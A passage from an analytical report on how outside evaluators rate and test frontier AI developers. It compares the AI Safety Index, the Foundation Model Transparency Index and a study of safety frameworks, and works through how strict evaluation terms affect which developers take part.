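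Z.ai and Alibaba are useful to compare because their overall scores are almost identical. Z.ai told the institute that it had commissioned no outside testing before release. Alibaba did not answer, and the institute found no public mention of such testing. Both received an F for risk assessment. Reviewers apparently treated silence much like an admission, as the theory predicts, but Z.ai gained no visible benefit from its candour.

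In other areas, companies may have benefited from not disclosing information. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing of GPT-5.5 finished only after its staff were using the model widely. The institute recommended that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal use before such use begins. Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not say when their testing took place, received no such recommendation, and got the same grade as OpenAI for risk assessment. Reviewers also disagreed about how to treat missing evidence on whistleblowing. Some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted in the companies' favour that nobody had reported retaliation there.

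Most changes between editions are too small to interpret. One step on the grading scale, such as from C to C+, is about 0.3 points, and only xAI's score in the table changed by more than that. It fell by 0.58 in the edition for which xAI stopped answering. Not answering may have contributed to the fall, but reviewers also criticised xAI because people had used its Grok model to create sexualised images of real people, including minors. The institute also changed some of the indicators between editions.

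The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and cannot easily tell poor transparency from poor practice. Another objection is that some indicators measure agreement with a policy position, such as whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it would be safe. A company could have excellent evaluations and still reject that position.

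### Ratings that need no survey

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford University published in October 2023 and again in May 2024, scores developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose, from how they build a model to how people use it. Omissions therefore directly lower a developer's score. This removes the reviewer's discretion, but a developer can still score well by openly describing weak tests. Reuel and colleagues found that the index confirmed how uneven developers' reporting is, but they note that it covers evaluations of risk only in broad terms and rates developers' own reports for only 14 models.

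A rating can also rely entirely on documents that companies have already published. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' safety policies against 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. A company that combined the best practices found among the 12 would have scored 54%, so companies could make up much of the shortfall by adopting practices that others already follow.

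This study did not require anyone to answer questions, but it covered only companies with a published safety policy. According to the Future of Life Institute, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral have not published one. A company could therefore score 8% for a weak policy but receive no score if it published none.

Stelling and colleagues argue that public ratings may encourage improvement because companies care about their reputation with regulators and potential employees. They did not measure this effect, and found that some companies had weakened their commitments. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index shows how hard the effect would be to detect. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all scored slightly higher in summer 2026 than a year earlier, although the institute reports that all four had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause development if their models became too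 dangerous.

### Strict terms and willingness to take part

Evaluators learn more if they can see internal records, stay longer and publish without needing the developer's permission, but developers may refuse such terms. Whether strict terms are worthwhile depends on how many developers refuse them and, above all, on which ones.

Suppose that four of ten developers have a serious safety fault. Under lenient terms, all ten take part and each evaluation has a 30% chance of finding a fault if there is one, so evaluators find 1.2 faults on average. Strict terms raise the chance of finding a fault to 80%.

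| Who takes part | Developers evaluated | Faults found on average |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, on lenient terms | 10 | 1.2 |
| Everyone except two faulty developers, on strict terms | 8 | 1.6 |
| Everyone except three faulty developers, on strict terms | 7 | 0.8 |
| Everyone except four sound developers, on strict terms | 6 | 3.2 |

Evaluators find the most faults in the case with the lowest participation, because the developers that leave are the sound ones. These developers might leave to protect trade secrets, for example. If faulty developers leave instead, strict terms can be worse than lenient ones even though most of the industry still takes part. Refusals matter less if readers treat them as a warning sign, which would bring back the pressure to disclose. Readers can do this only if they know that a developer declined an offer.

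No study has compared strict and lenient terms in AI while holding other things constant, and individual cases suggest different conclusions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's Frontier Risk Report although METR could publish without their approval, so the right to publish does not always drive developers away. But METR and Redwood Research considered the risk of discouraging future invitations when they wrote their report on the Hugging Face incident. Evaluators who soften a report for this reason give up some quality to protect participation.

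Other fields provide only a little evidence. The pollution audits in Gujarat were compulsory, so the experiment could not show how many plants would have refused stricter terms. No one has shown how far Rule 17g-5's requirements for rating agencies explain why so few unsolicited ratings seem to have appeared.

Developers cannot withdraw from compulsory evaluation, but they can still cooperate as little as the law allows, for example by answering questions slowly or interpreting requests narrowly. A legal duty to give evaluators access may therefore increase the number of evaluations immediately, but improve their quality only if someone enforces the details of that duty.

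### Measured effects and predictions

Some claims about access rest on observations of AI evaluations, while others are predictions from theory or from other industries.

| Claimed effect | Evidence from AI | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing private records changes an evaluator's conclusions | METR withdrew some criticisms of Anthropic's reports and found an error in one of its surveys | Observed in a few cases, with no comparison group |
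| Third parties report in more detail than developers | Reuel and colleagues | Measured for social impact only |
| Control of resources makes evaluators more independent | Adan and colleagues | Pattern in 12 projects, partly true by definition |
| Public ratings improve developers' conduct | Small changes in scores, with no comparison group | Prediction |
| Access duties lead to more evaluations | Testimony that regulation prompts tests | Prediction |
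| Longer testing finds more faults | Evaluators' own judgement | No known measurement |
| Publication rights reduce participation | Individual cases that conflict | No known measurement |
| Independent payment or selection makes results more accurate | None, only studies of audits and bond ratings | No known measurement |

Researchers could measure the effect of testing time directly by planting a hidden fault in several models and randomly giving evaluation teams one week or four to find it. If teams found the fault in 50% of one-week evaluations and 80% of four-week evaluations, the study would need about 39 evaluations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The total of 78 is more than four times the 17 engagements in the AI Safety Index. A study with simpler models and shorter tasks would be cheaper, but its results might not apply to the most advanced systems.

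Measuring the effect of a law will be harder because so few companies are large enough to be covered. Once Illinois's audits begin, researchers could compare developers just above the revenue threshold with those just below it, but there may be only one or two on each side. A comparison over time could also mislead, since federal rules, new models or another serious incident might change developers' behaviour in the same year. Researchers could at least count evaluations more reliably than they can today if developers' reports under California's SB 53 also stated how much time each evaluator had and what it could see.
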